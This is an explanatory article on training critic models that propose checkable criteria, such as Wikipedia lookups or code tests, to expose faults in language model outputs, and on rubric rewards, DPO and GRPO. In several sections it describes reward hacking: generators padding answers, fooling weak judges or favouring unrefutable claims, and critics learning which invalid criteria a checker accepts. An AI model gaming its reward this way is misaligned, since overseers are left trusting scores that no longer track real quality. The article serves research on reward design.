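# Training a critic to propose checkable criteria that expose faults in language model outputs

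## Critics, generators and validators

In the training of language models, a critic is a model that reads another model's answer and names a fault in it. In one family of methods, the critic must name a single specific requirement that the answer probably breaks. An external check, such as an encyclopedia lookup or a test run of a program, then determines whether the answer breaks it. The result can then be used to train both models.

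*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model wrote an eight-sentence biography of Amina Wadud, an American Muslim theologian. The sixth sentence said she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. A second model objected to that sentence on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. The system settles such disputes by checking Wikipedia. The objection is correct here, since Wadud led the prayer in March 2005 in Synod House, which belongs to the Episcopal cathedral next door, after three mosques had refused to host the service.

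The model that wrote the biography is the generator, and it is usually the one developers want to improve. The model that objected is the critic. The validator decides whether the disputed claim is false. In this example it is a program that compares one claim at a time with Wikipedia, but it can also be a test run or a third language model. If the claim is found false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic therefore gains nothing by objecting to a correct sentence, and the rewards discourage objections too vague to check. Before training, Wu and colleagues' critic had instead objected to the biography's opening sentence, denying that Wadud is a prominent scholar based in the United States, an objection that mixes the question of where she lives with the question of how well known she is.

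The fourth sentence looks as wrong as the sixth. It calls Wadud a professor at the University of Durham, but she taught at Virginia Commonwealth University from 1992 to 2007. The critic did not flag this error, which makes no difference to the outcome because one confirmed fault already reduces the generator's reward to 0.

In the example, the requirement that the claim about the mosque be true is a criterion, meaning one specific requirement that a validator can judge an output to have met or not met. Wu and colleagues call this a rubric, but most other papers use "rubric" for the whole set of criteria for one prompt, often with weights. Using separate words makes the two ideas easier to follow.

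### Why free-form answers are hard to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This score, called the reward, is easy to produce when a task has a checkable answer. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to such tasks, where a program compares a number with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. A task like writing a biography has no single correct answer, and two good biographies may share few phrases, so older metrics that measured overlap with a reference answer tended to agree poorly with human preferences.

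What a biography does have is a long list of requirements. Wu and colleagues write $C(s)$ for the set of criteria that belong to a prompt $s$, and $R(s,a,c)$ for a function that returns 1 if the output $a$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it does not. An output counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the ideal reward is a product:

$$\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c)$$

This is 1 for a faultless output and 0 for any other. For a biography, the list is long but finite, with roughly one entry per factual claim. For a program, the list includes every input the program might receive, and nobody can write all of those down.

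The formula also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one invented from start to finish. A developer who finds that too harsh has to weight the criteria, and the right weights differ from prompt to prompt. For code, Wu and colleagues ask whether correct handling of even numbers should count for more than correct handling of primes. They offer no general answer, and their method does not need one.

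### Substitutes for the missing reward

The oldest common response is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which one they would pick, and its prediction, a single number, becomes the reward. This takes little compute to run and works in any domain where people can state a preference. But the number doesn't show whether an answer lost points for a false date or for a dull style. Wolfe adds that reward models pick up on incidental features of the data, such as length and formatting. They are also reliable only on answers similar to those in their training data, and a generator's answers become less similar to those as it trains.

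The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, on which true quality falls as the measured reward rises. The paper connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, better answers tend to score higher. Under stronger optimization, the generator reaches unusual outputs whose scores no longer track their quality, and the easiest way to gain reward may then be longer answers, flattery or invented reasoning.

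Exhaustive checking replaces the single opaque number with many small verdicts. For biographies, a tool called FactScore uses a language model to split the text into atomic facts, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the fraction that hold. One drawback is the number of checks. Wu and colleagues count about 17 such facts in a four-sentence biography and about 30 in an eight-sentence one, so a training step that samples ten long biographies of one person needs some 300 lookups. The facts can also overlap. A sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can be split into "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer", "is a renowned Hong Kong singer" and so on. Each variant counts separately, so a single statement can dominate the score. Exhaustive checking is also impossible when nobody can list all the criteria, as with the inputs to a program.

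Much current work has settled on a compromise, a rubric scored by a judge, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes as a standard way to train on tasks without verifiable answers. An expert or a language model writes criteria for a prompt, and another language model, the judge, scores the output on each one. In one recipe Wolfe describes, a model writes seven to twenty criteria per prompt using an expert's reference answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward as $\sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the judge's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

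Such a reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric. Judges have known biases, such as favouring long answers and text they generated themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and treats hacking as training that increases the bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of the problem by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in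 medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A better judge reduces the problem but cannot supply requirements that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and it is far easier to list the facts an answer should contain than the ways it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this a likely explanation but do not claim to have demonstrated it. Their panel also consists of language models,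 and each configuration ran only once, but the reversal is hard to attribute to a weak judge because the same three models produced both results.

Researchers have tried to patch rubrics in several ways. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the generator's target keeps changing. A stronger judge measured useful but modest gains of up to 3% on one outside benchmark and up to 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a generator's exploits before training starts and repairs the rubric against them. It also criticises rubrics that change during training, because they adapt only to behaviour the generator has already shown. A critic that reads finished outputs has the same limitation.

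A critic with an external validator identifies what is wrong with an output, as a rubric does. Like exhaustive checking, it can use evidence from outside the models, but it needs only a few checks per output. It is still a proxy, and a generator could hack it. For example, the last sentence of the Wadud biography calls her an influential figure in interfaith dialogue, which a lookup is unlikely to refute. A generator rewarded only for passing checks could learn to write mostly claims of this kind.

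### DPO and GRPO

A training method has to turn a verdict of 0 or 1 into a change in the model's weights. Two methods appear often in this literature.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Earlier practice was to fit a reward model to such pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model on the pairs directly, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens the result to ordinary supervised learning. Training keeps an unchanged copy of the model as a reference. For each pair it works out how much likelier the preferred output has become relative to that copy, does the same for the rejected output, and adjusts the weights to widen the gap. For a preferred output $a^+$ and a rejected output $a^-$, the quantity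 to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how closely the model stays tied to the copy. Nothing here requires a human to choose the pairs. A biography that survived its check can serve as the preferred output and one that failed as the rejected output, and Wu and colleagues train on such pairs.

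Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses numerical rewards instead of pairs. The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, each output receives a reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose three of eight biographies pass their checks and earn 1, while the other five earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each passing biography is 0.625 above it and each failing one is 0.375 below. Training makes outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. The usual version first divides that distance by the spread of rewards in the group. Because GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline, it does not need a second network to estimate how much reward a prompt should yield. It also accepts graded rewards, such as a weighted rubric score, which may partly explain why it appears more often than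 any other method in Shan and Shao's table of rubric-guided systems.

With pass-or-fail rewards, DPO and GRPO can learn from a prompt only if some of its outputs pass and others fail. If all eight biographies pass, or all eight fail, DPO has no pair to train on, and in GRPO every reward equals the average. This is why Wu and colleagues sample several outputs per prompt. It also means that the generator learns nothing from a critic that never finds a fault or finds one in every output.

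### Searching for inputs and searching for criteria

A search for a model's failures can vary either the input or the criterion. Most red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, varies the input. The tester decides in advance what counts as a harmful answer and looks for a prompt that produces one. In the notation above, an input search holds $c$ constant and varies $s$ until $R(s,a,c)=0$ for the model's output $a$. A criterion search holds $s$ and $a$ constant and varies $c$ to find a criterion that the output fails.

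An input search over biographies looks for a person whose life the generator gets wrong, and it returns a name. A criterion search looks for what is wrong with a particular biography, such as a claim about a mosque in the biography of Wadud. An input search can reuse a single test, but a criterion search needs a validator that can judge requirements nobody had stated until the critic proposed them. Finding such a validator is often the harder part of the job.

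A critic that proposes test cases to find bugs in code is also doing a criterion search. This can be harder to see because a test case is an input, but it is an input to the program that the generator wrote. The generator's own input, the programming problem, stays the same throughout.

Trained critics of this kind descend from two lines of work. In the first, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of answers for human labelers to judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that labelers found more flaws with the critiques than without them, in about the same time. The second is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues set out for image classifiers in 2018. An attacker alters each picture slightly to cause a mistake, and the classifier trains on the altered pictures. Wu and colleagues apply this two-player setup to criteria instead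 of inputs. Critics have also been trained with reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) reports gains of about 9% on the tasks used in training and 6% on others with a 7-billion-parameter model.

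## Which criteria are valid, and how invalid ones are filtered out

A critic can object to a claim that the biography never makes, or to the absence of something nobody asked for. To keep such objections out of training, a developer needs to define a valid criterion, and three conditions cover most cases. A valid criterion is grounded, meaning that it concerns what the output says or does. It is also decidable, meaning that the validator can tell whether the output meets it, and required, meaning that the task calls for it.

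A criterion can be valid whether or not the output meets it. For example, "The claim that Amina Wadud is a theologian must be true" is a valid criterion for the biography described earlier, and the biography meets it. The critic should be rewarded only for valid criteria that the output fails to meet.

A criterion is also narrower than a critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) includes comments from CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code, on a short Python program. The user had asked for a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside "/safedir". ChatGPT's program only checked whether the path started with "/safedir". One of CriticGPT's objections was that an attacker could get around this check with a similarly named directory. Others were that the program opened files only for reading and that its error messages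 might reveal sensitive details.

Those comments together are a critique, free text that may mix correct and incorrect complaints. A score would be a single number for the program, without a reason. A criterion is one requirement that a validator can test. The complaint about directory names easily becomes the criterion that the function must refuse "/safedir2/notes.txt". That path begins with "/safedir", so ChatGPT's program would open the file. The criterion is grounded because it concerns what the program does, and decidable because a validator can create the file and call the function. The user also asked for exactly this restriction.

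### Borderline cases

The criterion behind CriticGPT's complaint about read-only access is not required, because the user never asked to write to files. The complaint is still true, and a validator could quickly confirm it. McAleese and colleagues say that the critic overstated the severity of such points. A trivial error, by contrast, can violate a valid criterion. If a biography gives a birth date that is one day off, it violates the criterion "the birth date must be correct", which is valid because a biography should contain only true claims.

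A task can require that "the essay is engaging", since a teacher may well want engaging essays, but readers disagree about which essays are engaging and no outside tool can resolve the disagreement. The developer could substitute a criterion that a validator can decide, such as "the essay opens with a specific incident", but the task doesn't require that, because plenty of engaging essays open some other way. Whether a criterion can be decided also depends on the validator. For example, a Wikipedia lookup can determine where Wadud led a prayer, but a program that runs unit tests can't.

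Compound criteria are a problem because they give one verdict on several requirements. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for writing rubrics automatically, and its style guide for criteria warns against "includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters". An answer that lists the alphabet without counting the letters would fail, although it is half right. The guide allows compound criteria when the parts are useless alone, as with the latitude and longitude of a palace. A compound criterion fails if any part fails, so a trained critic can also improve its chances of finding a failure by adding parts, including parts that the task does not require.

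A compound criterion can also make a check look more rigorous than it is. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models that answer questions about images. They send each criterion either to an exact check, such as comparing a time in the answer with the correct time, or to a language model acting as judge. They give the example of a criterion that a response correctly describes a man as wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. A language model could reduce this to "true", which an exact check would then compare with "true". The exact check would add nothing, because the language model had already made the judgment. Yu and colleagues therefore reserve exact checks for values taken from the response.

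Conditional criteria can fail on grounding. Tkachenko and colleagues give an example from a question about getting the anaesthetic lidocaine in a Nigerian village. Under the criterion, if the response mentions essential-medicine status, it must correctly call lidocaine an essential medicine. One answer never mentioned that status, so the criterion did not apply, but the language model that checked it marked the answer as failing.

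The hardest case is one of Wu and colleagues' own examples. The problem is to write a function that manages a drawing canvas, stored as a grid of zeros (empty pixels) and ones (filled pixels). Its "resize" operation changes the grid's dimensions, "filling the new area with empty pixels". The generator's program returns a new grid of zeros in the right size, so any existing drawing disappears.

Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty canvas to two by two, which the program handles correctly on any reading of the problem description. After training, it proposed resizing a two-by-two canvas of filled pixels to three by three. The program returns nine zeros, whereas a program that keeps the drawing returns four ones and five zeros. The critic's explanation was that the program contradicts the problem description, since resizing should preserve existing pixels "as in a normal drawing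 application".

The description doesn't quite state this. If "the new area" means the added strip, the old pixels should survive and the criterion is required, but if it means the whole resized canvas, the program is correct. The first reading is more natural, partly because the problem lists "clear" as a separate operation for blanking the canvas. But the critic had to rely on how drawing applications usually work, which is knowledge from outside the problem. The test is grounded and easy to run, but it is valid only if the first reading is correct.

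### What an unfiltered critic learns

A critic rewarded for each confirmed violation is also rewarded for each invalid criterion that isn't filtered out, so training makes such criteria more common. Yu and colleagues note that a misapplied criterion only adds noise when a developer scores a fixed set of answers, but a systematic scoring mistake becomes an incentive during reinforcement learning. Invalid criteria also harm the generator, because they put good outputs among the rejected examples and training then makes similar outputs less likely.

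CriticGPT is an early example of a critic trained without an external validator. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then compared several critiques of each altered program. They rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed anything severe, contained a nitpick or reported a bug that didn't exist, and they also gave it an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rating, then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with the predicted rating as the reward.

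The separate questions are useful because one critique may correctly describe a serious bug but add a false claim, while another raises two minor quibbles and makes no mistake. McAleese and colleagues point out that the first is partly wrong but arguably more useful. That may be acceptable when a person reads the critique, but when the critique is used to compute an automatic reward, the false claim must be judged separately. This is one reason to limit a critic to a single criterion.

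CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But it invented bugs and nitpicked far more often than people did. Training reduced the rate compared with ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still call it "quite high". Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more spurious claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques per program and changing how strongly the selection favoured longer ones, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

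People were a useful filter. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's alone. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on other questions, such as whether it contained nitpicks. The "required" condition may therefore be hard to judge consistently, since even experienced programmers disagree about which true complaints matter. Critiques were also a weak substitute for running the code. When contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair for a hard competition problem, without running either, the critiques did not help them significantly.

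### How Wu and colleagues check a claim

Wu and colleagues replace the contractor with automatic checks. For biographies, the critic's prompt requires exactly three lines: a reason, the number of the sentence with the most clearly verifiable error, and the wrong claim in at most eight words. In the prompt's worked example, a short text about Albert Einstein includes the claim that he was born in New York City, and the critic should return that claim and its sentence number.

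The validator first tests for textual entailment, meaning that a reader who accepts the cited sentence must also accept the claim. Suppose the critic cites the sentence about the mosque and returns the claim that Wadud was born in Egypt. That claim is false, so a Wikipedia lookup alone would report an error, even though the biography never mentions where she was born. The entailment test rejects the proposal because the cited sentence does not imply the claim. Wu and colleagues added the test to stop the critic from injecting information that the biography doesn't contain.

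If the claim passes, FactScore's single-fact verifier looks it up in Wikipedia and returns true or false. The two steps use the claim and the sentence number, but neither checks the critic's reason, so a critic can earn its reward for a real error that it explains badly.

The entailment test enforces grounding. The "required" condition needs no separate test, since every factual claim in a biography should be true. Decidability is less well enforced. The prompt encourages the critic to choose verifiable claims, but the lookup has only two results, so a claim that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts is still marked true or false. The format also prevents the critic from objecting to omissions. A biography of Wadud that left out the 2005 prayer would arguably be poor, but the critic could not object because no sentence in the biography could entail the missing fact.

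Yu and colleagues protect grounding differently, by limiting what the models can see. A language model extracts a value from the answer, and an exact check then compares it with the correct value. They hide the correct value from the extractor because it might otherwise copy that value instead of reading the answer. They also hide the image from both the extractor and the judge, because a model that saw it might fill in a detail the answer had left out.

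Filtering out invalid criteria protects the critic's training better than the generator's. Wu and colleagues add a rejected proposal to the critic's negative examples whether the criterion was invalid or the output met it, which discourages both kinds of failure. The generator, however, receives a score of 1 whenever the critic fails to prove a fault. A biography full of errors can therefore pass if the critic names a claim the biography doesn't contain.

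### How Wu and colleagues check a test

For code, the critic proposes only an input, such as a function call with its arguments. It is instructed in its prompt not to state the expected output, so the validator needs another source for the right answer. The AceCoder dataset that Wu and colleagues use has test cases but no reference solutions, so they had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write solutions and kept only those that passed the dataset's tests. They report a pass rate of 99.7% for the resulting set.

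The validator first runs the critic's input on the reference solution. If the run fails or produces no well-defined output, the test is invalid. Otherwise, that output becomes the expected output, and the validator runs the same input on the generator's program. The program passes if its output matches, while a different output or a crash counts as a fault.

Running the program guarantees that the criterion is grounded, because the verdict depends on what the program actually does. Running the reference solution tests whether the criterion is decidable. The "required" condition is the weak point, because the validator treats whatever the reference solution does as what the task requires. In the canvas example, the validator would confirm the critic's objection if the reference solution preserved old pixels and reject it if the solution started from a blank grid. The problem statement is ambiguous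 here, so unless one of the dataset's tests resizes a canvas with filled pixels, the verdict depends on how a 7-billion-parameter model wrote one line of the reference solution.

Inputs the problem never mentions have the same effect. Before training, the critic's notes on the canvas listed zero and negative dimensions as cases to consider, but the problem gives no rule for a canvas of width −1. In Python, code like the generator's produces empty rows for that width and raises no error. If the reference solution did the same, a program that sensibly rejected the width with an error message would count as faulty.

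The 99.7% figure measures agreement with the same tests that Wu and colleagues used to select the solutions, so it is less reassuring than it looks. GPT-4o wrote those tests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some are wrong. The pass rate is also least informative about the inputs that ordinary tests miss, which are the ones a good critic looks for.

The reference solution and the generator may also share mistakes, especially since one of the two generators in the experiment was the model that wrote the solutions. When both programs make the same error, their outputs match and the fault goes unnoticed. To check whether this affected the results, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with solutions from GPT-4o. The generator's average score across the coding benchmarks was 56.5, compared with 56.6 with the original solutions and 55.1 before training. The improvement therefore does not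 depend on the generator and the reference solutions coming from the same model family, though this comparison does not measure how many of the confirmed faults were real.

### Filters for open-ended tasks

Wu and colleagues can largely assume that the "required" condition is met, because a biography needs true claims and a program needs correct outputs. In medical advice or a business plan, a critic could name hundreds of things that an answer lacks, most of them unimportant. Research on writing rubrics automatically has had to address this problem. Those rubrics' criteria apply to every answer to a prompt, but many of the filters used on them could also screen a critic's proposals.

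Tkachenko and colleagues' pipeline includes a step that resembles a critic. One language model call writes the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion in the current rubric, similar to the simulated exploits in *RubricArmor*. A separate call sees only the task and this answer, and lists concrete defects. To keep the list relevant, it must leave out any item that concerns something the user did not raise if the answer would still correctly address the user's actual question without that item.

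A further call turns the remaining defects into criteria under written rules. It must skip defects that are vague, purely stylistic, impossible to grade objectively or already covered by the rubric, and split any defect that contains several requirements. These rules mostly serve decidability, as does a rule about sources. If a criterion demands specific content, such as a number or a quotation, that content must appear in the prompt, follow from it by ordinary reasoning or be common knowledge. Otherwise, a checker that only looks for a number would reward an answer with an invented number.

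The "required" condition gets the most careful treatment. A criterion should reward a correct result rather than a particular method of reaching it. Before writing down each criterion, the model must try to come up with an answer that meets it but is wrong about the central question, and a correct answer that fails it by taking a different route. If it can, it should drop the criterion, reword it or give it a low weight. For example, the criterion that an essay should open with a specific incident would fail this test.

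All of these rules are instructions in a prompt, so they work only as well as the model follows them. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the step as a whole, including the search for defects, and did not test each rule separately, so the evidence for any one rule is indirect. They scored answers from eight models with the generated rubric and with an expert-written one, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Across four benchmarks, average agreement rose from 0.362 to 0.388 after this step.

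Another kind of filter depends on which answers satisfy a criterion, not on how it is worded. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes criteria after seeing the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. A misalignment filter then discards any criterion that favours answers from a weaker model, Llama3-8B, over answers from a stronger one, GPT-4o. A redundancy filter removes criteria that largely repeat others. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals.

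The reasoning behind the filters is statistical. Each criterion in effect votes on which of two answers is better, and the rubric adds up the votes. In the simplest case there are $m$ criteria with equal weights. Each favours the better answer by an average margin $\mu$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. If $\mu$ is positive, then

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

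When the criteria are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the bound shrinks exponentially as criteria are added. Correlation limits this benefit, so at $\rho = 0.2$ even a hundred criteria count for less than five independent ones. The misalignment filter targets criteria with a negative margin, since these push the total towards the worse answer. When a critic proposes one criterion at a time, there are no others to offset a misaligned one, so it can decide the whole reward.

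Poor criteria can be worse than none. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult questions, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy fell to 42.9% with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone, and rose to 66.8% when the model also saw sample answers while writing the rubric. The full method reached 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with a weighting scheme that corrects for overlap. Shen and colleagues did not test the method with each filter removed, so how much of the gain comes from filtering is unknown.

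The misalignment filter uses the stronger model as a stand-in for what the task requires. Shen and colleagues warn that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, an honest statement of uncertainty or a refusal, and they recommend switching the filter off in such domains. This failure would be a particular problem for a critic of a strong generator. If the stronger model habitually gives overconfident advice and the weaker one does not, the weaker model scores better on a criterion against overconfidence, so the filter discards the criterion that exposes the fault.

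Tkachenko and colleagues use a more tolerant version. They take five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, check each answer against a criterion three times, and subtract the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. They discard the criterion only if the difference is below −0.10. The estimate is rough because there are so few answers. If one of the weaker model's answers switches from fail to pass, the difference drops by about 0.33. They also use a language model to find criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

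In one of their examples, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. The pipeline had added a criterion that the answer should not state with certainty whether the condition is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it by writing "what you're describing is anaphylaxis", while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed by writing that it could be anaphylaxis. The criterion is grounded and decidable, but it rewards hedging in an emergency, and the physicians' rubric for this question had no similar criterion. With this and the other additions, the generated rubric ranked Gemini's answer above Claude's, while the physicians' rubric ranked Claude's higher. After filtering, Claude's answer ranked higher again, and agreement with the physicians' ranking of eight answers rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

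That example is a single question, and average effects are much smaller. The first round of filtering raised average agreement across the four benchmarks from 0.395 to 0.408, but lowered it on one of them, a set of everyday consumer tasks. The filter also removes valid criteria. In the peanut example, it dropped the requirement that the answer should not suggest driving to hospital when an ambulance is available. The task surely requires this, but nearly every answer complies, so the criterion adds little to a rubric written in advance. A critic that reads each answer can propose it only for the rare answer that recommends driving.

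### How accurate the validator must be

No filter is perfect, so it matters how much error the training can tolerate. Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. Their generator, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote eight-sentence biographies, had a FactScore of 0.619 before training, meaning that about 62% of its claims were correct. The score was 0.817 after training with the real validator and 0.607 after training with random verdicts. The drop of 0.012 from the starting score may be chance, because scores for the full method varied by about 0.016 between repeated runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the noise made the generator worse than it was before training, but the safer conclusion is that random verdicts taught it nothing useful. Random verdicts contain no information, so this test gives little evidence about a validator that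 is wrong one time in ten.

Suppose a validator confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 10% of all other proposals. If 40 of every 100 proposals identify a real violation, the validator confirms 36 of those and 6 of the other 60, so 36 of its 42 confirmations, or 86%, are correct. Confirming 42% of proposals is realistic. In Wu and colleagues' coding experiment, between about 34% and 42% of the critics' tests exposed a fault according to the validator.

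Now suppose that the generator has improved and only 10 of every 100 proposals identify a real violation. The validator confirms 9 of these and 9 of the other 90, so only half of its confirmations are correct. The validator is exactly as accurate as before, but real faults have become rarer while false alarms have not. In general, if a share $p$ of proposals is real, the share of confirmations that is correct is

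$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

For an output with no faults, $p$ is 0 and every confirmation is wrong. Validation must therefore become more accurate as the generator improves. When 10% of proposals are real, reducing wrong confirmations helps more than catching more real violations. A validator that caught every real violation would raise the share of correct confirmations only from 50% to 53%. Restoring the share to 86% would require cutting the rate of wrong confirmations from 10% to about 1.7%.

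Adding checks makes a good output more likely to fail at least one by mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a preferred output as one that passes all its checks, and their critic proposes four criteria per biography. If each check wrongly fails a faultless biography 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the biography has a 34% chance of failing at least one.

An error rate of 10% may be too low an estimate when a language model does the checking. Tkachenko and colleagues found that their checker, GPT-5 mini, agreed with experts 72.5% of the time when both judged the same answers against a subset of 367 criteria. People without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts only 64% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from criteria that are hard to decide. But GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria over eight repeated runs, so repeating the check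 will remove few of its mistakes. The arithmetic above also uses a fixed rate of wrong confirmations, whereas a critic in training can learn which invalid criteria such a checker reliably accepts and propose them more often.

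## Why one well-chosen check can stand in for all of them

An accurate validator can check only the criteria it is given. When a critic targets one claim in an eight-sentence biography, about thirty others go unchecked, yet the generator's reward may depend on that one check. Wu and colleagues justify using a single check with a short derivation that turns a long list of checks into a game between two models.

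### From every criterion to the worst one

The derivation starts from the ideal reward, the product of all the verdicts. Because each verdict is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

$$\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c) = \min_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c)$$

If a biography's verdicts are 1, 1, 0 and 1, their product and minimum are both 0, and if every verdict is 1, both are 1. This also holds for an infinite list of verdicts, such as one for each input to a program, because a single 0 makes both 0. But the verdicts have to be yes or no, because three criteria that a judge scores at 0.9 each have a product of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.9.

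Now add a critic that reads the output and proposes one criterion. The verdict on its proposal can't be lower than the smallest verdict on the list, and the two are equal if the critic names a violated criterion whenever one exists. Such a critic gives the generator exactly the ideal reward with a single check. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the minimum over criteria with a minimum over critics:

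$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, which writes the output $a$ for a prompt $s$, and $\pi_c$ is the critic, which reads both and proposes the criterion $c$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts, outputs and proposed criteria. Training the generator raises this average, and training the critic lowers it.

The critic has to see the output before it chooses a check. Suppose a generator writes ten versions of a biography, each with one error in a different claim. A check chosen in advance would catch only one of the errors, and the generator's average reward would be 0.9. A critic that reads each version first can catch all ten, which brings the average reward to 0, as it should be when every version contains an error.

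This game has the same solution as the original problem only under certain conditions. The critic must be able to propose any criterion the output violates. Wu and colleagues' biography critic can't object to omissions, so a biography that leaves out something essential may still count as faultless. The validator must be accurate, since a wrong verdict on the one criterion it checks becomes a wrong verdict on the whole output. The set of criteria must also be well defined. In the canvas problem, readers can disagree about whether resizing should preserve the drawing, so the smallest verdict depends on whose list of criteria the validator uses. Even if these conditions hold, Wu and colleagues' method of updating the two models in turn does not guarantee a critic that always finds a violated criterion.

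The rule that an output must meet every criterion is also stricter than common practice. Most rubric-based systems add up or average the scores on individual criteria, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes as the default. With a sum, an output can offset a serious failure by meeting easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral should not get lost in a long text.

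On the medical test cases, this training lowered the model's score on physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then sorted the same training criteria into groups and counted a group only if all its criteria held. Training with the groups gave a score of 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. In a refined version of the method, partial credit for each group worked about as well as strict credit (36.3 against 36.8). These results support judging criteria together, but they don't show that the improvement comes from strictness.

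*AdvancedIF* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions under different rewards. When rewarded only for meeting every criterion, the model fully satisfied 58.1% of test prompts, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met and 51.4% before training. But the test counts only answers that meet every criterion, so it favours the all-or-nothing reward. The fractional reward did better on one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation, by 64.4 to 56.4. The paper reports 55.7 for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8, so its rank is unclear.

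### A random check and a targeted check

Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, show how much the choice of criterion matters. Before training, its eight-sentence biographies averaged 22.5 correct facts and 12.0 wrong ones, so checking one fact at random would find an error 35% of the time. After training, they averaged 24.3 correct facts and 3.0 wrong ones, and a random check would find an error 11% of the time.

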